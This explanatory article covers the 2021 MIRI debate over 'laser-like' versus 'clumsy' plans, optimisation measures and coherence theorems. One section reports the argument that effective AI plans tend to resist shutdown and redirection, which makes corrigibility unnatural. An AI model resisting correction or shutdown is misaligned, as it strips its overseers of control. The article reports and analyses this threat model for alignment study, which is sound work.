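# Must capable AI planning force outcomes into a narrow target? The "laser versus clumsy plan" distinction

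## What is the difference between a "laser-like" and a "clumsy" plan?

The terms "laser-like plan" and "clumsy plan" come from a dispute about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers hold that the ability to carry out very difficult projects would itself lead an AI to push events strongly toward a particular outcome, and that nobody yet knows how to choose that outcome. Others expect to get most of what people need from AI that doesn't push so strongly. In September 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the first view as a claim about plans. He argued that clumsy plans fail because they ignore circumstances, include impossible steps or contain steps that undo one another. In his view, plans that work are like lasers because their steps reinforce one another, which lets them reach a narrow target under many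 different circumstances.

### The conversation of September 2021

Soares was restating the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who thinks it extremely difficult to align a highly capable AI, that is, to get it to aim at what its makers intend. On 5 and 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky argued about this with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, in a Discord chat that Soares moderated and MIRI later published. Ngo began by suggesting that from a certain point AI systems would do most of the alignment work themselves. He found it plausible that people would build systems that were far better than humans at understanding the world but much less given to pursuing goals in it. He saw some evidence for this in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks and showed little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's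 performance to many memorised "shallow patterns", regularities that solve familiar cases without a general method, and suspected that more of the same would not add up to general intelligence.

Much of the second session was about the word "consequentialist", which Yudkowsky applies to any process that selects actions because of the outcomes they lead to. He does not mean the ethical theory, and the process need not involve a mind that thinks about consequences. Ngo tried to locate a cat's consequentialism somewhere between the part of its brain that recognises a mouse and the part that moves its limbs. Yudkowsky attributed it to the whole animal and its history. When a cat misses a mouse, learning adjusts small parts of its brain, using machinery that natural selection shaped. The resulting habits all help the cat catch mice, even if no part of its brain is searching for anything when it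 pounces. Yudkowsky also asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It would have no psychology, but he thought it would be dangerous for the same reason as a paperclip-seeking mind.

Yudkowsky made the laser comparison near the end, while discussing arithmetic. A long chain of correct reasoning about numbers ends in a statement that is still true and still about numbers, although nothing in the reasoner's head checks each step against every number. He said that the pieces of such reasoning all point the same way, "like photons in a laser lasing", with no mechanism enforcing the agreement at every point. Later in the same message, he applied the idea to choices, using an example about trading apples and oranges.

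Soares applied the idea to plans in a 12 September summary of what he took Yudkowsky to have been trying to convey. Its two main points are that the consequentialism is in the plan and not in the thinking behind it, and that a plan good enough to work is "pretty consequentialist in practice". The contrast between clumsy and laser-like plans first appears in this summary. It is Soares's paraphrase, which he marked with phrases such as "as I understand it", and he asked Yudkowsky to poke holes in it.

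### One Saturday, two plans

Soares wrote that GPT-3 could not produce a very detailed plan for saving the world, and that a detailed plan forced out of a large language model would not work. He used that forced plan as his example of a clumsy one. A smaller example shows the same defects. A family has to be at a wedding in another town by three o'clock on Saturday, with a cake. Their plan has four steps: return the hired suit on Friday to save a day's rent; put on the suit on Saturday; take the 10.40 train; and, while on the train, fetch the cake from the baker at home. Each step sounds reasonable by itself, but the suit will already have been returned, the 10.40 runs only on weekdays, and nobody on the train can fetch a cake from home.

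In a better plan, the family fetches the cake on Friday, keeps the suit, aims for a train an hour earlier than necessary and asks a neighbour with a car to stay near the phone. Somebody checks the departures before leaving the house, so that if the railway cancels the train, the family learns in time to ring the neighbour and use the spare hour to drive.

Most of the vocabulary of the dispute fits this example:

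- A **plan** is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold, meant to bring about some outcome.
- Its **target** is the set of outcomes it is meant to reach: here, every version of the Saturday in which the family sits down by three, properly dressed, with the cake.
- **Narrowing outcomes** means making a small set of outcomes far more likely than it would have been without the plan. Soares speaks of funnelling history into a narrow band.
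- **Course correction** covers the parts of a plan that detect and undo departures from the target, such as the check on departures and the neighbour.
- **Coherence** is the property that a system's choices do not work against one another by its own lights. Returning on Friday a suit needed on Saturday violates it.

"Plan" has a wide meaning here. The family might write nothing down and deal with trouble as it arises, and they would still be carrying out a plan under the definition above. Soares thought it misleading to picture an AI handing over a single document, and more realistic to picture a system that replans as it goes. He thought this was also easier, because such a system has to handle only the contingencies that are beginning to arise. He also counted a loop of humans and AI replanning together as a plan. The argument therefore can't be dismissed just because AI systems seldom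 write complete plans in advance. But the word covers so many arrangements that we learn very little about a system's internal machinery from knowing that it carries out a plan.

Soares accepted this consequence deliberately. He wrote that if a plan for founding a company succeeds virtually every time anybody executes it, whatever competitors do, it must contain general methods for noticing and countering rivals. He considered such a plan alarming "regardless of its source", even if nothing resembling an agent wrote it.

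"Laser-like" and "clumsy" name the ends of a scale, and most human plans fall somewhere between them. Soares also treats the difference as a matter of degree, saying that plans work "insofar as" they behave like a consequentialist. He and Ngo differ on the separate question of whether AI systems will move along the scale gradually or in a jump. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which Ngo wrote later that month, describes a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He reasons that a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction. Soares expected a "phase shift" when AI systems begin to make deep and laser-like plans, though he admitted that the shallow kind had already gone further than he had foreseen.

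### Five claims in one argument

Soares's summary runs together several claims that stand or fall on different evidence.

1. Plans that achieve hard things narrow outcomes.
2. They narrow outcomes only insofar as they are coherent.
3. Ordinary training tends to produce systems that make such plans. Soares speaks of an "attractor", and the attractor claim, more fully, is that many different training methods tend to end in the same place.
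4. The tasks that matter most need such plans. The task that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world.
5. The effectiveness of a plan does not fix its target, and effective plans tend to resist redirection.

The first two claims are about plans, and their truth doesn't depend on computers. Soares argues for the first by saying that if short sequences of simple actions could save the world, people could just get started. This argument is suggestive at best, since a task can also be hard because it takes a vast amount of routine labour. The third claim is about machine learning, so observations of trained systems bear on it directly. The fourth depends as much on politics and engineering as on the nature of minds. A person can consistently accept the first two, as Soares guessed that Ngo might,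 and reject the third or the fourth.

The fifth claim turns the account of good planning into a warning. If the address in the family's plan were changed to a racecourse, the same foresight would get them there on time. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* gives the general principle, orthogonality, that means-end reasoning can find the means to "a free choice of end". Good planning therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but showing that disaster is likely takes a further argument. In November 2021, while preparing a summary of the debate for his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning. He still thought there was a fair chance that the reasoning would aim at a good enough goal without much special effort.

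A plan resists redirection because it is built to correct its course. Suppose an aunt hears a storm warning and hides the neighbour's car keys. If the neighbour's plan is built around arriving by three, the missing keys are a setback like a cancelled train, and a good plan has a way round setbacks. In Soares's laser analogy, a beam that has to hit a small, distant target needs ways to refocus when it meets fog and to correct its path when it meets mirrors. Shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam, and altering its aims is like putting up mirrors. The AI's makers want a plan that overcomes every disturbance except the ones they cause. An AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance is "corrigible", and Soares called the combination of corrigibility with overcoming all other disturbances a very unnatural sort of object to ask for.

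### What Yudkowsky and Ngo made of it

On the evening of 12 September, Yudkowsky replied only to the summary's passage about fog and mirrors. He wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" and added that, to him at least, it conveyed why corrigibility runs contrary to powerful planning and is not merely a separate matter. He neither endorsed nor corrected the rest of the summary, so the sentence about clumsy plans failing is Soares's interpretation of his view. Yudkowsky also asked readers of the logs not to call anything in them his "main" argument, because he had chosen his points to suit his particular disagreement with Ngo. Refuting the laser argument would therefore not refute his other reasons for pessimism.

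Ngo did not answer the summary directly in the published log. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 14 September, he agreed that a large amount of consequentialism is very dangerous, but disputed how far this one idea determines events before highly consequentialist AI exists. Soares guessed that much of Ngo's hope lay in an intermediate stage, in which people learn practical alignment and perhaps save the world with "non-laserlike-systems". Ngo gave the message a thumbs-up. So he mainly disputes claims 3 and 4.

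Ngo also made a more general complaint in his summary of that session, *3rd discussion*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in an earlier debate, about AI systems that improve themselves, and was doing so again. Ngo argued that such abstractions become far messier when applied to the real world, and that both times Yudkowsky had predicted a dramatic jump with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. Yudkowsky replied that pointing to messiness doesn't help predict anything unless one can say how it changes the outcome. Ngo thought one could, because messiness makes the outcome less like what the abstraction predicts. The earlier debate gives Ngo some support, since Yudkowsky conceded that AI had become powerful through sheer computing power, a route he had not considered. But this is a single precedent, and Yudkowsky maintained that his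 old argument had been right about its own subject.

### Every possible mind, or the first ones built?

Each of the five claims can be read in three ways. The strongest reading is that the claim is true of every possible capable mind. The middle reading is that it will be true of the first sufficiently capable systems people build unless somebody does difficult extra work to prevent it. The weakest reading is that it describes only a tendency, one pressure among several. A single coherent design for a capable mind that lacks the claimed property would refute only the strongest reading.

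Yudkowsky repeatedly takes the middle position on what minds must be like. When Ngo summarised him on 8 September as believing that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected to that phrase, replying that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He said that one could "in principle" build a system that drives red cars and is totally incapable of driving blue ones, but that the first red-car driver found by gradient descent, the standard training method, which improves a network by many small adjustments, is liable to drive blue cars too. Three days earlier he had said that somebody with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

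Soares's summary contains the same concession about plans. Speaking for his model of Yudkowsky, he wrote that a designer with enough mastery could build a mind whose plans always trip over themselves along one axis, just as one could build the mind with the false belief about arithmetic. "But you don't get this for free," he added, because generic training pulls the other way. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky likewise grants that the space of possible minds is very large but expects that the first general AI will probably not be one of the safer kinds. Shah had written that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way" to constrain the goals of plans. He and Yudkowsky discussed replacing this with Yudkowsky's wording, that one should expect catastrophe "by default".

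The session of 14 September supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky remarked that if this were a question of thermodynamics, he could end the debate by telling people they were proposing a perpetual motion machine, but he did not claim that kind of certainty. His example of a task he expects to need a dangerous AI was making two strawberries that are identical down to the cells and putting them on a plate. He told Ngo that there might be a way to do it that is not laser-like, but that it would come after the laser-like way had already ended the world.

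Some of Yudkowsky's language is much stronger. When asked on 8 September why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, he replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water". That remark is consistent with his concessions, which are about minds rather than plans. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's logs, he treats it as almost true by definition that a plan that works steers towards some outcomes, and as a default that training produces systems that plan this way. Soares, too, called the link between working and coherence "fairly tautological" when he compared it with drawing an accurate map. On shutdown, Yudkowsky spoke of a "stronger default", because a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days proposing systems that would allow it and every proposal had failed.

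This default would be much less alarming if developers had several decades to depart from it. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a very few groups would have general AI for between three months and two years before it spread to people who would use it recklessly, and he thought the hard extra work would not be finished by then.

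## How can one measure how far a plan narrows outcomes?

Testing the claim that plans for hard things narrow outcomes requires a way to measure how much a given plan narrows them. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a unit for this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, thirteen years before his debate with Ngo. He scored an outcome by how rarely anything as good would turn up if nobody were trying.

### Counting in bits

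The measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, by the lights of whoever made the plan, and a probability for each outcome in the absence of planning. In simple cases the probabilities come from counting the outcomes and treating them as equally likely. One then takes the outcome that the plan reached, adds up the probability of every outcome ranked at least as high, and converts the total into bits:

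bits of optimisation = −log₂ (probability, without the plan, of an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each of which can be up or down, and opens at only one of the 1,024 possible settings. Somebody who sets the switches at random has one chance in 1,024 of opening it. An owner who knows the setting and uses it narrows the outcomes by 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If two settings opened the lock, opening it would take 9 bits of narrowing. A target that one unplanned outcome in a million would reach takes about 20. An outcome that falls short of the best can still score above zero. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good.

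Yudkowsky took logarithms because the fractions are often extremely small. You would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. He admitted that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal against which to measure rougher methods. After a reader pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things, he replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain.

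The formula scores an outcome, so a burglar who opens the lock with a lucky guess gets the same 10 bits as the owner. To score a plan, one has to know how it would do over many attempts. Yudkowsky suggested comparing the plan's expected value with that of all the other plans available. A simpler method, closer to the definition of narrowing used here, is to compare how likely the target is to be reached with the plan and without it.

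### What course correction adds

If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If each step can be retried once, and the retries are also independent, a step fails only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole project about 95% of the time. The gap widens as projects get longer. With 100 steps, the project succeeds about 0.6% of the time without retries and about 78% of the time with them.

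This supports Soares's view that long plans need ways of dealing with trouble, but retries work this well only under favourable assumptions. Somebody has to notice each failure, and it must still be possible to try again. If people notice only four failures in five, the 20-step project succeeds about 79% of the time. Whatever spoiled the first attempt must also not spoil the second. For example, a storm that stops the family's train may also close the road to the neighbour's car. But retrying takes very little intelligence, and a worker with a checklist and spare parts can retry many steps.

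The improvement from retries adds little to the count in bits. Suppose 1 in 1,024 unplanned outcomes would reach the project's target. Without retries, the plan makes the target about 367 times as likely, or 8.5 bits. With retries, the plan makes the target about 974 times as likely, or 9.9 bits. A project that usually fails and one that nearly always works therefore differ by only 1.4 bits. Soares's laser comparison is largely about reliability under changing circumstances, and someone who looked only at the number of bits could miss that reliability.

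### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, put reliability at the centre. He defines an optimising system by four things:

- a **configuration space**, meaning all the ways in which the parts of the system could be arranged;
- a **target set**, a small part of that space towards which the system tends to move;
- a **basin of attraction**, the larger set of starting points from which it gets there;
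- **robustness**, meaning that the system still heads for the same target set after a disturbance.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and improves it in small steps. If somebody overwrites the current guess with a 3 while the program is running, the program takes longer but arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if changed this way. Flint also imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next day. Moving billiard balls don't recover from disturbances like this, because a nudge to one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

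Yudkowsky measures how improbable an outcome was, while Flint asks whether the whole system, planner and surroundings together, recovers from disturbances. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would absurdly class a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a tiny share of all the places they could be. Flint's definition excludes the cap because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

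Robustness comes in degrees. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley recovers from a shove but not from a wall across its path. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the wall. The robot also introduces new weaknesses, since changing a few of its memory cells can disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint uses "retargetability" to mean that a microscopic change can give a system a new target while leaving it an optimising system. The robot has this property, the ball alone lacks it, and a tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

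Fires and black holes also fit the definition, because they reach the same end from many starts. A fire leaves ash wherever in the wood it begins, and matter that comes too close to a black hole ends up inside it from any direction. Neither involves a plan, so a steady tendency towards a narrow end does not prove that anything has been choosing actions for their consequences. Retargetability helps distinguish planning from these cases. A small change to the address would send the wedding family to a racecourse, but no small change would make a fire build a house. The warning that effective planning can serve almost any end applies to systems that one can retarget.

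Flint's account does not yield a single number. One reader asked how much smaller than the whole space the target set has to be, and whether leaving out one configuration would be enough. Another noticed that the answer depends on how one describes the system. Adding enough dummy variables that always return to zero to the description makes the basin as large as one likes while the target set stays the same size, so a weak system looks powerful.

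### Unlikely compared with what?

The count in bits is just as sensitive to description. Suppose a burglar knows that the owner of the ten-switch lock is lazy and never leaves more than three switches up. Only 176 settings meet that condition, so opening the lock now counts as about 7.5 bits instead of 10. The lock and the open door are the same as before, but the baseline, the set of probabilities that stands for "without the plan", has changed.

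*Measuring Optimization Power* calls for a measure of the "unoptimized probabilities" but gives no general rule for choosing one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to be one's beliefs about what happens if one does nothing or takes some default action. Different baselines give the wedding family very different scores. If the default is to stay in bed, the family practically never reaches the wedding, and the score for getting there has no upper limit. If the default is to set off without a plan, and the family then arrives on one Saturday in four, the score is 2 bits.

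People also tend to use their own abilities as a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard, because they reach it with no apparent effort. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress at all. The same habit could distort judgements about whether an AI's plan is laser-like, since steps that look routine to an expert may be very improbable by any baseline that leaves the expert out. Designers also need a baseline to build quantilisers, which are planners proposed as a safer kind that draw options from the baseline and choose at random among the better ones.

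Another objection, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, was that the measure ignores the number of trials. A burglar who tries every setting of the lock will get in after at most 1,024 attempts, and he earns the same 10 bits as the owner, who needed one attempt. The commenter concluded that the figure depended mainly on the size of the problem. Yudkowsky had already told another reader that he wasn't trying to measure how much effort a search takes, because a problem that one kind of search can't solve may be trivial for another. That is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it weakens the link between hard tasks and narrow targets, because a task with a very narrow target can still be solved without foresight if mistakes do little harm.

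An outcome can score many bits without having been planned. Any exact sequence of 30 coin tosses, for example, scores 30 bits when measured against a preference for precisely that sequence. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to ask whether attributing a goal helps to predict or compress the observations by enough to justify the extra assumption. One of his readers added that it also matters what a planner would have achieved. If any planner at work would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was no planner, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

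### Narrow in which respect?

Yudkowsky illustrated a further complication with a switch that determines whether the world survives. Nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, but the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else, perhaps as one photon of waste heat that makes no difference to anybody. The world has become more orderly by the planner's ranking, although total physical disorder has not fallen.

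So a plan can fix one variable and leave all the others as open as they were, or more open. The claim that it "narrows outcomes" is incomplete unless it specifies in which respect. The family's plan determines where four or five people will be at three o'clock, but not which road they take, what the weather is like or how everyone else in town spends the afternoon. A plan may need to control only a small part of history to succeed, though Soares's phrase about funnelling history into a narrow band suggests something more sweeping.

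The number of bits also doesn't measure the stakes. Saving the world with Yudkowsky's switch counts as 1 bit. Arranging a pack of 52 cards in an order chosen beforehand counts as about 226 bits, because there are roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet it harms nobody. We therefore can't judge how dangerous a plan is from its score alone. Even a plan with a low score could be dangerous if the one yes-or-no variable it fixed was whether an AI's operators can still switch it off.

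### Whose possibilities?

After MIRI published the September 2021 conversation, a reader raised a more basic difficulty in the comments. The world turns out in only one way, and alternative outcomes exist only in somebody's model of it, so it is unclear whose alternatives a plan eliminates when it narrows outcomes. If they are ours, the claim is that the system reaches its target across the range of situations we think could have occurred, which is close to Flint's account. If they are the system's own, the claim is that something in the system, or in the process that produced it, predicted several outcomes and selected among them. The reader suspected that Yudkowsky meant the system's own alternatives, but found that some of Soares's wording fitted the first interpretation better.

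Yudkowsky first responded by drawing a comparison with thermodynamics. A gas is in only one arrangement at any moment, but physicists still say it has high entropy, because many arrangements are compatible with what they know about it. Another participant in the thread took the funnel literally, and argued that although everything about a particular funnel may be determined, water still ends up in narrow-necked bottles far more often where there are funnels.

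The reader then proposed calling a system an "outcome pump" if, judged from outside, it reliably achieves outcomes, and a "consequentialist" only if it actually selects by expected consequences. On this reading, MIRI's substantial claim is that only a consequentialist can be an outcome pump. The reader thought this claim needed some restriction, because of the fires and black holes, and suggested limiting it to systems that are robust or retargetable enough.

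Yudkowsky wanted to drop that sense of "consequentialist" and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote, arguing that nearly every key concept is already implicit in the work. He allowed that the engine matters when people object, as they often do, that some human once did the work in question without the feared result. One then has to look at the human and the circumstances to see why. The reader was not convinced that the work should be studied first, and suspected that physicists had arrived at the concept of work by thinking about particular engines.

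Yudkowsky's reply fits his earlier remarks about the malfunctioning time machine, and it makes sense for the first claim, which concerns what a plan achieves. It is less helpful for predicting what training will produce. Knowing the work two systems have already done would not distinguish one that has memorised responses from one that compares outcomes, since they can do the same work in every test so far and still differ in the next.

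### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) had already divided optimisation in a similar way. **Selection** means comparing many candidates and keeping the best. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs and evaluates possible solutions one after another, then outputs one. Only the final output matters, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. **Control** means steering a single course. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor readings to adjust its flight, but it flies only once, and each adjustment affects which later ones are available. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back until the user found the target.

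The distinction between selection and control explains why the baseline is harder to define in some cases than in others. In selection, somebody has specified the candidates and how to score them, so one can compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. Demski called that situation "fairly objective". With a controller, the paths not taken are all hypothetical, it is unclear what an unoptimised path would look like, and an observer may have to infer what the controller is aiming at. The patient burglar is selecting when he works through the settings of the lock. If the lock jammed for good after one wrong setting, he would have to open it by control, and knowing the number of possible settings would help him very little.

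Most plans for acting in the world, like the lock that jams, allow only one try. A founder can simulate a company's launch many times in a spreadsheet but can launch it only once in a given market. Demski pointed out that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put selection inside it. A chess program can't take back its moves, but it chooses each one by examining many possible continuations. One can score it as a selector, by whether it finds moves that rank highly in its own model of the game, and as a controller, by whether it wins. For an AI acting outside a board game, the two scores can differ widely, because the best of a million candidate plans may still fail if the model that ranked them was wrong.

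A system can control outcomes effectively without searching internally. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing alternatives, and a plant achieves much more complicated results with no apparent representation of a goal. Demski objected to a definition that counted a system as an optimiser only if it searched internally for options that scored well on an explicit objective. He argued that this left out powerful plant-like systems, and warned that such a system might push hard towards a bad outcome without ever explicitly planning a betrayal. Selection can also happen earlier, as when engineers use a search process to train a neural network to control a robot. The finished network may then control the robot without doing any searching itself.

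Demski thought "selection" and "control" might be two ways of analysing the same object rather than two kinds of object, with both needed to understand the chess program. He ended his post by saying he was still somewhat confused about the issue.

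## Does a plan that works have to be coherent?

Soares's second claim was that plans narrow outcomes only insofar as they are coherent. His example of incoherence is a trader who gives 5 oranges for 2 apples and then gives 2 apples for 4 oranges. After both trades, the trader has the same number of apples and one fewer orange. A trader who starts with 20 oranges can repeat the two trades 16 times, which leaves 4 oranges, too few to trade again.

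No single exchange rate makes both trades sensible. Suppose the trader values one apple as much as r oranges. Giving 5 oranges for 2 apples is sensible only if r is at least 2.5, and giving 2 apples for 4 oranges is sensible only if r is at most 2. An observer can spot the mistake without knowing whether apples are better than oranges, as long as the trader prefers more fruit to less.

Decision theorists call a course of action **dominated** if another available course is better in at least one respect the chooser cares about and worse in none. A **money pump** is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together form a dominated course. Coherence arguments start from the premise that a capable system will avoid dominated courses, and conclude that it will act as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

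A plan can be wasteful and still work. A trader who starts the day with 20 oranges and needs 10 by evening can go through ten foolish rounds of trading, losing one orange in each, and still have enough. So how coherent a plan must be depends on how much waste the task allows.

### From fruit to utility functions

The single measure of value is usually expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit such a function. They considered somebody choosing between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and set four conditions:

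- **Completeness**: of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity**: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence**: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.
- **Continuity**: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

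They proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities only summarise the preferences. Doubling all of them changes no choice, and the person need not have any numbers in mind. The theorem is not about waste or exploitation, so connecting the four conditions with success takes a further argument.

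Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) offers several arguments of that kind. One adapts the Allais paradox, a finding about how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of u, the first preference requires u to be greater than 0.9. The second requires 0.45 to be greater than 0.5u, so u must be less than 0.9.

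The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front, so these preferences violate independence. Yudkowsky shows how this violation can lose a person money. A switch selects which gamble the person will play if the coin comes up tails, and it starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up tails, the person now prefers the certain million and pays a second penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved money whichever way the coin landed.

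In another of Yudkowsky's cases, where nobody exploits anybody, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would save one child for $1 million, a dialysis machine would save 3 people for $100,000, and hygiene training for nurses would save about 100 for $10,000. If Robert buys the transplant and turns down the other two, he saves one person when he could have saved 103 for $890,000 less. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more people, one can describe him as paying up to some fixed price per life, such as $500,000, at least for options small enough to fit his budget. Robert may never think of such a price, and might find the idea repugnant.

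This is a better model of a plan than the fruit market, since plans can fail through waste without a swindler. But Yudkowsky accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and his prediction about powerful AI is about how it will look to us. If humans can't catch the AI wasting anything, it will seem to them to have consistent preferences. He also admitted in a footnote that none of his demonstrations is strictly a coherence theorem. He thought the real argument was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he didn't know how to demonstrate simply.

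### Could any behaviour count as coherent?

The orange trader is making a mistake if all that matters is how much fruit is left at the end, but perhaps not if the trader loves haggling or would gladly give up an orange to have apples in the house for an afternoon. Shah generalised this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). If outcomes are whole histories of the world, then for any behaviour we can write a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it occurs and 0 to every other. All behaviour therefore maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about what a system will do from knowing that it maximises one.

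Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), illustrated the objection with a creature that only twitches. The creature might have refined preferences about entire histories, and twitching might satisfy them perfectly. Similarly, people pay an airline to take them away and pay again to come home. They end up where they started with less money, but they don't feel cheated because they wanted the trip.

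Shah later compared the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to a method of compression. Recording somebody's choice between every pair of 100 outcomes takes 4,950 entries, while a ranking takes only 100, and a utility function similarly compresses preferences over gambles. He pointed out that in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything, the theorem reduces to little more than transitivity. He found it implausible that anyone could infer a catastrophe from transitivity alone. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but for reasons other than the theorem.

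In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought Shah had missed a connection. He calls a system goal-directed if describing its goal gives a shorter way to predict its behavior. A utility function that lists every twitch is no shorter than the list of twitches, so the twitching creature fails his test. Shah replied that he had already considered and argued against a similar definition.

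Grace herself answered that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't make it logically necessary. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and that some possible creatures may have no such preferences.

One commenter on Shah's essay objected that Shah had missed how the original argument works. The commenter said that training that scores later results will penalise paths that run in circles, so it will eliminate a taste for circular histories, even though somebody could write a utility function for that taste. Another commenter agreed that training could do this, but said that the argument then has two parts. The first is that the system cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very competent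 system that cares about them will pursue them in worrying ways. Without the first part, a system might be perfectly competent at satisfying a desire to act at random and never plan. This commenter strongly expected future AI to care about outcomes, but thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume this without argument.

Shah's objection is much weaker against the claim about plans, because a plan comes with a target already specified. The wedding family can't defend their first plan by saying that they might enjoy standing on a platform without a suit. Given their target, steps that undo one another count against the plan, whatever utility function one could invent for the people who carry it out.

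### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems they cite and raised a more basic objection, that none of them proves this.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about when preferences fit a utility function. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses: somebody whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest, because it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility. But it assumes the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

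Shah replied with a small theorem of his own about an agent that will name a price for any switch from one possible world to another. If no series of switches can drain the agent of money, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, since his agent has a price for every switch. He eventually agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found that sense odd.

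Others use the term more loosely. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an article on the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, includes two classes of result. In one, an agent must fit a certain pattern or else pursue dominated courses of action. In the other, an agent whose choices have certain properties fits a certain mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result belongs to the second class. The definition matters less than the gap Thornley found in the arguments, which assume completeness.

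### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Suppose a woman is deciding how to spend a year. Option A is a teaching post in Lisbon, A-plus is the same post with an extra €100, and B is a place on a research ship. She prefers A-plus to A. She has no preference between A and B, and she still has none between A-plus and B, because €100 is too little to settle a choice between such different options.

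This differs from indifference, because if she valued A and B equally, any improvement to A would make her prefer it to B. No utility function fits her preferences, since it would have to give A, B and A-plus the same number while giving A-plus a higher number than A.

She looks easy to exploit. Someone could offer her B for her A-plus, then A for her B, and she would have no reason to refuse either trade. She would end up with A when she could have kept A-plus. Thornley's remedy is a rule against taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up A-plus, so she must now refuse A and keep B. She has lost nothing by her own standards, and since she never preferred A to B, following the rule doesn't go against any of her preferences.

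Thornley argued that the rule never would if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent won't take a path where every option is worse than something it could have now, so it will still have at least one acceptable option later.

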